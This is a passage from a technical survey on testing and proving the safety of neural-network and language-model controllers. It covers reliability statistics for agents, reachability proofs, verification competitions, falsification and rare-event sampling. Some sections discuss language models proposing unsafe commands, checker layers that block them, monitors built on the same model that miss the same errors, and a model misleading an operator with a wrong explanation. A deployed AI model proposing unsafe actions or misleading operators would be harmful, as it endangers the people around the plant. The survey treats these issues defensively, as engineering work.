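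With a perfect record, there was also no drop in the pass rate for the tool to catch. Bhardwaj reports that "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features such as the tools used and the length of the answer, detected changes with 86% power where pass rates detected none. But he had not planted any faults, so it is unclear whether the detected changes were for the worse. He says that experiments with planted faults are in preparation. The trials were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, and he lists long tasks and physical actuators among the things he did not cover. AgentAssay is one author's evaluation of his own tool, so the three-valued rule, which rests on standard statistics, is better supported than the performance figures.

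### Success every time and success at least once

An average success rate can mislead in two directions. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and has to handle eight plant upsets in a month, the chance that it handles all eight is 0.9^8, or 43%. A system that passes a test only 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of passing at least once in five tries. Researchers write the chance of succeeding in all of k tries as pass^k and the chance of at least one success in k tries as pass@k. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may reasonably care about pass@k. For a controller, only pass^k is relevant, because it can't retry after the plant has overheated.

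Both calculations assume that every run has the same chance of success. Bjarnason and colleagues report a case where this is far from true. DeepSWE-preview, run with its own training software, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. If each task had a 34.4% chance, the agent would solve 88% of them at least once in five tries and 0.5% of them all five times. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some tasks almost every time and many almost never, so much of the variation was between tasks. An engineer therefore can't calculate pass^k from an average success rate and has to measure it by repeating each scenario.

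### What repeated runs show about current agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure such properties. The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of research tasks that need web browsing and file handling, and the group used the 165 tasks in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the group used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out those in which earlier work had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The group also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

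| Group of metrics | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost |
| Robustness | 3 | How much success remains when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
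| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how severe the harm is |

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, because the metric is meant to be independent of ability. If four runs in five succeed, the task scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. In a plant, that could mean opening a valve before starting the pump on one run and after starting it on the next. Most models coped well with failing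 tools, but a harmless rewording of the request could lower their success rate. Their confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it did not become a noticeably better predictor of which tasks they would fail.

Recent models broke constraints less often, but Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because severe violations are rare and an average hides them. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so an agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of runs scores 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.8 each, including safety would raise its average from 0.8 to about 0.85.

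The study has limits that matter for control loops. Neither benchmark involves a physical plant, each was run with a single agent program, and a language model judged the safety violations. Five runs per task are enough to show that agents are inconsistent, but an agent that succeeds in all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45%.

### When one failure kills

A probabilistic pass may seem unacceptable for a system whose first failure could kill someone. Few people, for example, would want to live near a reactor whose supervisory system had passed its tests with 95% confidence.

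The usual answer is to judge the system by its failure rate, as engineers have long done with hardware. Brakes, valves and engines all fail sometimes, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A tester who runs each scenario once and writes "pass" still accepts some risk of failure, but without estimating it. Since zero risk is impossible, testers have to settle how low the failure rate must be, which is much lower for a reactor than for a thermostat, and how good the evidence for that rate must be.

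But hardware practice applies less directly to software than the reply suggests. In the same comparison, Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Regulators accept that a part may wear out at random, but they do not accept random behavior in the program that controls it.

The statistics also assume independent runs. Two valves from different makers rarely stick at the same time, so an engineer can multiply their failure rates. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, which makes that multiplication invalid. Suppose one agent proposes an unsafe action in 1% of runs and a second agent misses 1% of unsafe proposals. If their errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through once in 10,000 runs. If both use the same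 model and the second tends to miss the same errors the first makes, it could be as often as once in 100. A fleet of cars with identical software has the same weakness, because a scene that causes one car to fail will probably cause the others to fail too.

Test runs must also take place under the conditions in which the system will be used, and they rarely do. Three thousand runs of the delivery drone in still air would have given a strong bound but no information about how it performs in wind. Pan and colleagues therefore hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and the evidence collected under them.

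Pan and colleagues also want the affected parts tested again whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow changes, because the old results describe a different configuration. Bhardwaj proposes starting the new sequential test from the earlier results to save runs, but his error guarantee holds only if the success rate has hardly changed, which is what the new test is meant to check. Operators who host the model themselves can freeze it, but those who rent one may not be able to retest as often as the provider updates it. On a single physical rig, 3,000 recovery tests of ten minutes each take 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous running. If the provider updated the model every month, these operators would have valid evidence for only about ten days of each month.

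## Can the safety of a learned controller be proved?

A proof can cover every starting point in the cruise control benchmark, which testing cannot do because the starting ranges contain infinitely many points. For small networks and plants with known equations, software can now find such proofs in seconds or minutes, but it can also fail to find one for a loop that is probably safe.

### Following a set of states through the loop

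The main method is reachability analysis. It computes the reachable set, which contains all the states the loop can get to from a given set of starting states. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, no run from those starts can break the requirement. For each control period, the tool does the following:

1. It takes the set of states the loop could be in.
2. It bounds the commands that the network could output over that set.
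3. It pushes the states and commands through the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible next state, and starts again from there.

A network with two neurons can show the calculation. As before, x is the car's deviation from its intended gap, and this deviation must stay within 2 metres. The neurons compute h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x), and the network outputs the command u = −0.5 h1 + 0.5 h2. The plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). The command simplifies to u = −0.5x, so the true deviation halves at every step. A tool can't simplify the formula for a larger network like this, so it has to work with bounds.

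Suppose x starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. Then h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the intervals for x and u gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, although the true range is only [−0.5, 0.5].

This result is an over-approximation: it contains every state the loop can reach and some that it can't. The method is still sound, because if the larger set is safe, the loop is too. But the excess carries into the next step. Here the interval grows by half each time and reaches 2.25 metres at step 2, so the tool can no longer prove the requirement and has to report "unknown", even though no real run gets beyond 1 metre.

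The bound on the command was exact, since the network does output every value between −0.5 and 0.5. The error came from the addition, which allowed x = 1 to occur together with u = 0.5, whereas the network always outputs −0.5 at x = 1. Better methods keep track of how the command depends on the state. On [−1, 1], h1 lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and h2 lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. Substituting these lines into the formula for u gives

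−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25,

so the next state lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, which is inside [−0.75, 0.75]. The set now shrinks.

| Steps | True largest deviation | Bound from lines | Bound from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 58 |

Splitting the starting set also helps. With plain intervals, one step takes the half [0, 1] to [−0.5, 1] and the half [−1, 0] to [−1, 0.5]. Together these cover exactly the starting set, [−1, 1], so the loop can never leave it. The tool has proved the requirement for all time by computing a single step.

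Over-approximation also grows in realistic problems. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares its own method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, on a simulated rover near an obstacle. The set of starting states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as the paper's method left for a half-second run, and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second run. The paper's method works backwards from the failure states on a grid that covers the whole state space, which gives tighter results but restricts it to plants with few state variables. At 100 points per variable, a plant with three variables needs a million grid points and one with twelve needs 10^24.

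### What the tools proved in 2026

Four tools took part in the 2026 ARCH competition, and they differ mainly in how they represent sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, box-like shapes whose sides can slant and curve, for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with lines, as in the example, and describes the plant's motion with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval for its error. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it represents the network's sets with zonotopes, which have flat sides. immrax tracks intervals or polytopes and is very fast, but it assumes the controller updates its command continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command for a control period.

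Sasaki and colleagues report these results. "Violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the requirement, and a dash means the report gives no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring (3 controllers) | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved | 3 proved |
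| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | – | proved, 7.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (8 cases) | 3 proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | – | 2 proved, 2 violated |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 1 violated, 1 unknown | 1 proved, 1 violated | – | 1 proved, 1 violated |
| Airplane | violated | violated | – | violated |
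| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | unclear | proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 411.6 s | proved, 134.9 s | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22.5 s | proved, 32.6 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | – | – |

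The immrax result for attitude control is unclear because the report's table lists it as violated and the text as proved.

CORA's cruise control proof took about 3 seconds and covers 50 control periods. The cart-pole is harder to prove safe, partly because its requirement covers 500 control periods (10 seconds, with a controller update every 0.02 seconds). CORA completed that proof only after the starting range of each of the four state variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

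No tool has proved the docking controller safe from the full set of starting states. In this case, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit of 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance, in metres and seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the suite. The starting set also leaves very little room for loose bounds. At its worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, while the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds when the range of starting velocities was halved, which raises the smallest starting margin from 0.007 to about 0.2. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe from the full set as well.

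All of these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools that returned from 2025 settled essentially the same cases as before. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting the time for its double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### Checking the network alone

Checking a network by itself is easier. A verification tool takes a set of inputs and proves that the outputs stay within a required set, for example that no small change to an image's pixels changes its label. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) reports that tools have done this for networks with up to tens of thousands of neurons.

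Tools for verifying neural networks compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN runs on graphics processors and computes bounds from lines, as in the example above. If the bounds are too loose, it uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones, for instance by treating a neuron's active and inactive cases separately, and bounds each again. In the competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150.

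When two tools disagree, rounding can make it hard to tell which answer is wrong. Many verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so a tool that proved a property and a tool that refuted it could both count as correct. In 2026 the input of a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly. If its output missed by up to 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result no longer counted against tools that had proved the property.

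A proof about the network alone doesn't prove that the loop is safe. In the two-neuron example, the bounds on the command were exact, but the proof about the loop still failed. Fink and colleagues add that delayed consequences and instability can make it impossible to reduce a question about the loop to one about a single output.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch-and-bound to the whole loop. Its program, CLIPPER, lays out all the time steps as one long calculation in which the network and the plant's equations alternate. It first tries a quick method, which draws a box around the states at each step. If that fails, it computes linear bounds through the whole chain, so that the bounds on a late state still depend on the starting state. If these are still too loose, it splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable, at any time step, choosing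 the split it estimates will tighten the bounds most. With the problem split into 96 pieces, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

Akinwande and colleagues count 10 of 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH suite as solved. In four of those 10, the requirement does not hold, and "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of the eight instances where it does hold, and CORA proved it in five. Neither proved it for the quadrotor or the docking case. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on cruise control and CORA took 60, but CLIPPER was slower on both navigation instances. These tests used plants that move in discrete steps, so the times are not comparable with those in the table.

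### Certificates

Most reachability proofs cover only a finite time horizon. A certificate is a function of the state that can prove a property for all time through a condition on a single step. Below, x⁺ is the state one step after x.

A barrier function B proves that the loop never reaches an unsafe state. It must satisfy

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
- B(x⁺) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

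Every run starts with B at or below zero and can never raise it above zero, so it can't enter the unsafe region.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the loop settles at a target state, here x = 0. It must satisfy

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else,
- V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

If V and the loop's equations are continuous and V grows without limit with distance from the target, the state converges to the target from any starting state. In continuous time, the last condition is that V decreases along the plant's motion.

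The two-neuron car halves its gap error x at each step, so x⁺ = 0.5x. It starts within 1 metre of its intended gap and is unsafe when it is more than 2 metres from that gap. V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because V(x⁺) = 0.25x². B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier function because x² ≤ 1 implies that B(x⁺) = 0.25x² − 1 ≤ −0.75.

Now suppose the radar misreads the gap by n metres, so that x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5n. If the error is never larger than 1 metre, a deviation of up to 1 metre stays within 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre, so B still works and the car stays safe. V no longer works, because an error can push the car away from a perfect gap, and the car may never settle there. If the error can reach 1.5 metres, B fails too, because a deviation of 1 metre can become 1.25 metres. The car can still be proved safe with another barrier function, x² − 4, because from any deviation up to 2 metres, the next one is at most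 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 metres.

A failed certificate doesn't show that a loop is unsafe, but finding one that works is difficult. Researchers often train a second network as a candidate certificate. Because the certificate's inequalities concern only one step, they can use tools that check a network on its own to test whether the candidate satisfies the inequalities at every state. Fink and colleagues describe constructing certificates for large nonlinear networks as an open research problem. Lin and colleagues note that one kind of barrier function for noisy measurements may not exist if the error bound is too large.

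### Training for a proof, and repairing after a failed one

The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, which must pass an obstacle and reach a goal. The developers trained the standard controller on individual states. They trained the robust one on whole sets of states to make it less sensitive to small differences. CORA proved the standard controller safe in 411.6 seconds and the robust one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

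Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, include the reachable sets in the training objective. At each training step, their program computes the sets with fast linear bounds, then adjusts the network to shrink them and move them towards the goal and away from obstacles. In one experiment, they trained two controllers with different weights on the size of the sets. Both drove a simulated vehicle almost identically, but the bounds were much tighter for the controller with the higher weight, so a fast tool could prove more about it. This training encourages safety but doesn't guarantee it, so the finished controller still needs a proof.

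If the proof fails, engineers can try to repair the controller. Changing only the last command before a collision is often too late, because a car may already be going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that can change earlier commands too. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one command per cell. When the reachable set includes an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for commands that would keep the loop safe, first at the latest step and then at earlier ones. Two repairs may need different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver combines them. All other cells keep their original commands.

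In a simple cruise control task, where the car must not hit a lead car travelling at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five controllers tried and proved them safe for all time. With only the collision states as input and full braking as the only repair allowed, it took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells. Retraining the same type of controller on its failures also led to a proof, but changed 97% of the cells.

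A controller for a simulated robot car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but an attempt to prove it safe failed at the third step. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the proof failed because the original controller had a rare fault or because the bounds were too loose. They also proved three of their own cell-based controllers safe for a docking task, but this leaves the ARCH docking case open.

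### What a proof covers

A proof applies only to the equations that the tool analysed, and small changes to them can reverse the result. For the single pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirement for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The same controller violates the requirement if it updates continuously, as modelled in immrax, or if the pendulum itself moves in discrete steps, as in the version used by Akinwande and colleagues. A command delay on real hardware would change the equations again. Engineers have to establish separately which equations match the plant, because the proof can't show this.

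A proof can also depend on assumptions about people. In the collision avoidance benchmark, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that the requirement holds if the pilot always picks the middle of the allowed accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one.

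The benchmark controllers also receive the exact state of the plant, while a real car has to estimate its gap from a radar or a camera. A camera is especially difficult because nobody has equations for every image it might produce. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem for a taxiing aircraft whose network estimates its position and heading from pictures of the runway. They replaced the camera and network with the true values plus a bounded error, and took the bounds from the errors the network made on simulated images. With bounds wide enough for 99.68% of those errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds, even if the error is always the worst the bounds allow. With bounds wide enough for 99.7%, the proof failed for that controller but succeeded for one with different settings.

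About one error in 300 on the test images lies outside the proved bounds. The guarantee no longer applies after such an error, though a single one would probably do no harm because the proof allows for the worst error within the bounds all the time. Fog or a dirty lens could make such errors common. The proof still gives a stronger result than random testing would. In the same paper, the researchers simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state of a rover. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the researchers' analysis found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

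A proof cannot correct a weak requirement. For example, even a car that ignores the braking passes under the cruise control benchmark's 5-second limit.

### Language models in the loop

No current method can prove such properties for a language model that supervises a plant. The ARCH networks have at most a thousand neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. α,β-CROWN supports transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so the architecture alone doesn't rule out a proof. But the tools bound a network's output over ranges of numbers, and no useful range contains every message a plant operator might type. Adding two words can reverse a message's meaning, as in "open the valve" and "do not open the valve". The model also feeds each token it generates back in as input, so a 500-token answer involves a loop of 500 steps before the plant receives a command.

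Random sampling creates a more basic problem. The model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software removes the unlikely tokens, the model could produce any text up to the length limit, including every dangerous command that the pipeline would accept. Even a reachability tool with unlimited computing power would have to report this loop as unsafe.

Engineers can instead assume that the model may propose any command and prove that a checker blocks every dangerous one. In the car example, suppose a language model proposes the command u. The checker passes it on if |x + u| ≤ 2 and otherwise substitutes −0.5x. If the checker accepts the proposal, the next deviation is at most 2 metres. If it rejects the proposal, the deviation halves. The deviation therefore stays within 2 metres whatever the model proposes, and the proof remains valid when the provider replaces the model.

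In a real car, the checker must predict more than one step ahead. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 70 metres away, a checker that predicts only a tenth of a second ahead finds 67 metres of clear road and approves the command, although a crash is unavoidable. The checker must verify that full braking after the proposed command could still stop the car in time. It must also use the plant's state at the moment the command takes effect, because that state may have changed while the model was computing its answer.

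Interlocks are easier to verify because they have a limited number of states. Twenty pumps and valves, each either on or off, have about a million combinations, and a model checker can check them all to confirm that no sequence of commands starts a pump against a closed valve. Deadlines are even easier. If a separate timer stops each attempt after 20 seconds and the pipeline allows three attempts, the fallback takes over after at most 60 seconds, whatever the model writes.

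All these guarantees apply only to commands that go through the checks. A language model can issue only safe commands and still give an operator a wrong explanation, which may lead the operator to open the valve by hand.

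## How are rare failures found and counted in simulation?

When engineers can't prove that a control loop is safe, because the network is too large or nobody has equations for the whole loop, they turn to simulation, where a crash does no harm. Simulated runs can help answer whether the loop can fail at all and how often it would fail in use. These questions need different methods, because a program that searches for failures will find them far more often than they would happen in use. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, adds an intermediate goal, finding the most likely failure.

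### Searching for a failure

Falsification is a directed search for a run that breaks a requirement. The search aims to lower the robustness value, which turns negative when a run fails.

1. The tester describes a scenario with a short list of numbers, such as the lead car's acceleration in each five-second interval, and sets a permitted range for each.
2. The program picks a value for each number, simulates the run and computes its robustness value.
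3. An optimiser looks at the results so far and picks new numbers that it expects to give a lower value.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until the value is negative or it has used up its budget of simulations.

A successful search gives the engineer the exact inputs that caused the failure, so the failure is easy to replay. The search program only has to run the controller, so the network can be any size.

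A requirement that combines quantities with different units can mislead the search, because changes in one can hide changes in another. Simulations can also be slow. For models that take hours per run, the tool ARIsTEO fits a fast approximation, searches it for failures, and then checks each one on the original model.

### What the search tools found in 2026

The ARCH competition also has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools with a baseline that picks inputs uniformly at random. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per trial.

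The table shows results for two of the tools with a fixed input format. ForeSee handles mixed units by working on one part of the formula at a time. CRLFal trains a neural network to choose inputs during a run, rewarding it at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation. It used at most 100 simulations per trial. The averages cover only successful trials, and a dash means there is no result.

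| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a line of five cars, the last gap never exceeds 40 | 10 of 10, average 16 | 10 of 10, average 5 | 10 of 10, average 39 |
| A neural network returns a levitating magnet to its target position | 10 of 10, average 277 | – | 10 of 10, average 127 |
| A car with an automatic gearbox stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, average 31 | 8 of 10, average 473 |
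| In a line of five cars, the last gap keeps returning to at least 8 for 5 seconds | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10, average 44 | 8 of 10, average 523 |

Random search did well where failures were common, and beat ForeSee on the easiest requirement. On the last two requirements, it found no failures in 15,000 simulations.

GLLMPro, one of the new entrants, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. In all ten trials, GLLMPro violated the gearbox requirement on its first simulation. The prompt included the requirement and the signal names, so GPT-5 could have guessed from "throttle", "brake" and a speed limit that full throttle would exceed the limit. GPT-5 may also have seen this benchmark in training, since it has been public for years. The names helped less on the magnet benchmark, where GLLMPro needed 158 simulations on average. Ψ-TaLiRo, which fits a statistical model to earlier results, needed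 76. ATheNA needed 53, but its developers had reverse-engineered the magnet model to write hints for the search, and the competition's independent checker did not confirm ATheNA's results on this benchmark.

None of the tools found a failure in a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner, partly because the tools did not all attempt the same requirements.

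### The most likely path to a failure

An optimiser that only lowers the robustness value may find a failure that would almost never happen, such as one that needs every radar reading to have the largest permitted error. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a reinforcement learning problem, in which an adversary learns by trial and error to make the system fail. In its usual form, the method works as follows:

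1. At each time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error, a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement.
2. The simulator advances by one step and reports whether the system has failed.
3. The adversary's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more. If the run ends without a failure, the adversary also pays a penalty, which is larger the further the system was from failing.
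4. After many runs, the adversary has learned to cause failures with disturbances that are as ordinary as possible.

Suppose two paths lead to a crash. In one, a single radar reading is wrong by six standard deviations and the next nine are exact. In the other, ten readings in a row are each wrong by one standard deviation. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the logarithms of the two probability densities differ by 6²/2 − 10 × 1²/2 = 13. The path with ten small errors is therefore e^13, or about 440,000, times as likely. An engineer should fix that failure first, even though none of its individual errors is large.

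An early application was a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists later uses in driving simulators, autonomous electric ferries and planning by language models.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to failure, but it doesn't give a failure rate. That path is only one of a vast number, and the less likely ones combined may account for most of the risk. The adversary may also miss the most likely path, because it can only choose from those it has tried.

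### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios at random, as they would occur in use, and count the failures. If the true failure probability is p and the tester makes N independent runs, the relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by p²) is

(1 − p) / (pN).

If p is the probability that a simulation run ends in failure, estimating it with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p independent runs. For a p of one in a million, that is about 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, they would take 32 years on one computer or about twelve days on a thousand. Being 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of p takes almost four times as many runs. An upper bound takes fewer runs, since by the 3/n rule 3 million runs without a failure are enough to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

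Statistical model checking combines this kind of sampling with a formal requirement. The engineer models the plant and its surroundings as stochastic timed automata, which are state machines with clocks and random delays. A tool then simulates many runs, checks each one against the requirement, and reports a probability with a confidence level. Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC*, connected one such tool, UPPAAL SMC, to Python so that a network built in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, can act as the controller in the simulated loop. A statistical model checker doesn't have to bound the network's outputs, as the reachability tools do, so it can handle large networks.

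Rare failures are hard to count by simply running many simulations. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs. This is precise enough to distinguish a loop that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time, but not to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

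### Making dangerous events common

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws scenarios from an altered distribution q instead of the real one p, and estimates the failure probability as

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs x that fail.

The weight of each run is the ratio p(x)/q(x). If a scenario is a thousand times more common in the simulation than in reality, a failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

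Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one real drive in 10,000, and the cruise controller fails in 1% of those drives. Cut-ins then cause a failure in one drive in a million. The tester makes the cut-in happen in half of all simulated drives, which is 5,000 times the real rate, so each failure is counted as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 0.5% of the simulated drives now fail, and dividing 0.5% by 5,000 gives the real failure rate of one in a million. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 20,000 simulated drives, instead of the 100 million needed if cut-ins were simulated at their real rate.

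This calculation assumes that the tester knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the controller also fails in four of every million drives without a cut-in, perhaps because the radar misses a stationary lorry. The true failure rate is then about five in a million. Of the tester's 20,000 runs, 10,000 have no cut-in, and there is a 96% chance that none of them shows the lorry failure. The tester would then report one in a million, a fifth of the true rate, with a standard error of about 10%. In the other 4% of cases, a single lorry failure, with a weight of about 2, would raise the estimate to roughly 100 in a million.

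Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose methods can badly underestimate a system's failure rate when nobody can analyse its logic. Standard diagnostic checks may not reveal the underestimate. The standard error is based on the failures that the tester has seen, so it can't reflect a kind of failure that never appeared.

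One method estimates an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the rate itself. A neural network learns which scenarios fail and is trained to err toward calling safe scenarios dangerous. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of everything the network calls dangerous. If the network is inaccurate, the bound is looser but still valid. The guarantee requires that making a failing scenario more severe never makes it safe. Real controllers can violate this, for instance if a mild cut-in leads to a crash but a harder one triggers emergency braking that prevents it.

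### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting doesn't change the probabilities of events. It divides the path to a failure into stages that are each fairly likely, and spends more runs on the ones that get furthest. For the cruise controller, the stages could be successively smaller safety margins, with the last one at zero. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives the algorithm for fixed stages, which he applies to wireless networks:

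1. Start M runs from ordinary conditions.
2. Stop each run when it reaches the next stage or runs out of time. If it reached the stage, save the full state of the simulator.
3. Record the share of runs that reached the stage.
4. Pick saved states at random, with repeats allowed, until there are M runs again. Continue each from its saved state with fresh random events.
5. Repeat for the remaining stages, and multiply the recorded shares to get the failure probability.

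Six stages, each with a probability of 0.1, give an overall probability of one in a million. In López's approximate formula for the relative variance, each stage with probability p and M runs adds (1 − p)/(pM), so the total here is 6 × 0.9/(0.1M) = 54/M. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires M = 5,400, or 32,400 runs across the six stages, about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling. Most of these runs are also shorter than a full run because they start from a saved state. With two stages of probability 0.001 instead, the same formula gives about 400,000 runs.

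Engineers rarely know the right stages in advance. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes an adaptive version that sets each stage during the test, typically so that a fixed fraction of the runs passes it. Subset simulation, a related method, generates new samples at each stage by making small random changes to the ones that passed. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research methods with input from practitioners in the driving industry, found that some already use subset simulation or similar techniques. Their main complaint was that a scenario can have too many variables for these methods.

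The figure of 32,400 is a best case because the formula treats the stages as independent. In practice, many of the final runs may descend from the same early run. If only three of the original 5,400 runs have descendants at the end, the estimate depends on only three histories. An engineer can check for this by counting the surviving ancestors and repeating the whole procedure with new seeds.

Splitting also misses failures that don't pass gradually through the stages. In the stationary lorry example, the margin stays wide until the last moment. If this failure happens in four drives per million, it has about a 2% chance of appearing among the first 5,400 runs. The later runs start from states where the margin was already small, so they mostly explore other kinds of failure. If all the randomness in a scenario is in its starting conditions, splitting gains nothing, because every copy of a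 saved state continues identically.

### A driving test with learned adversarial traffic

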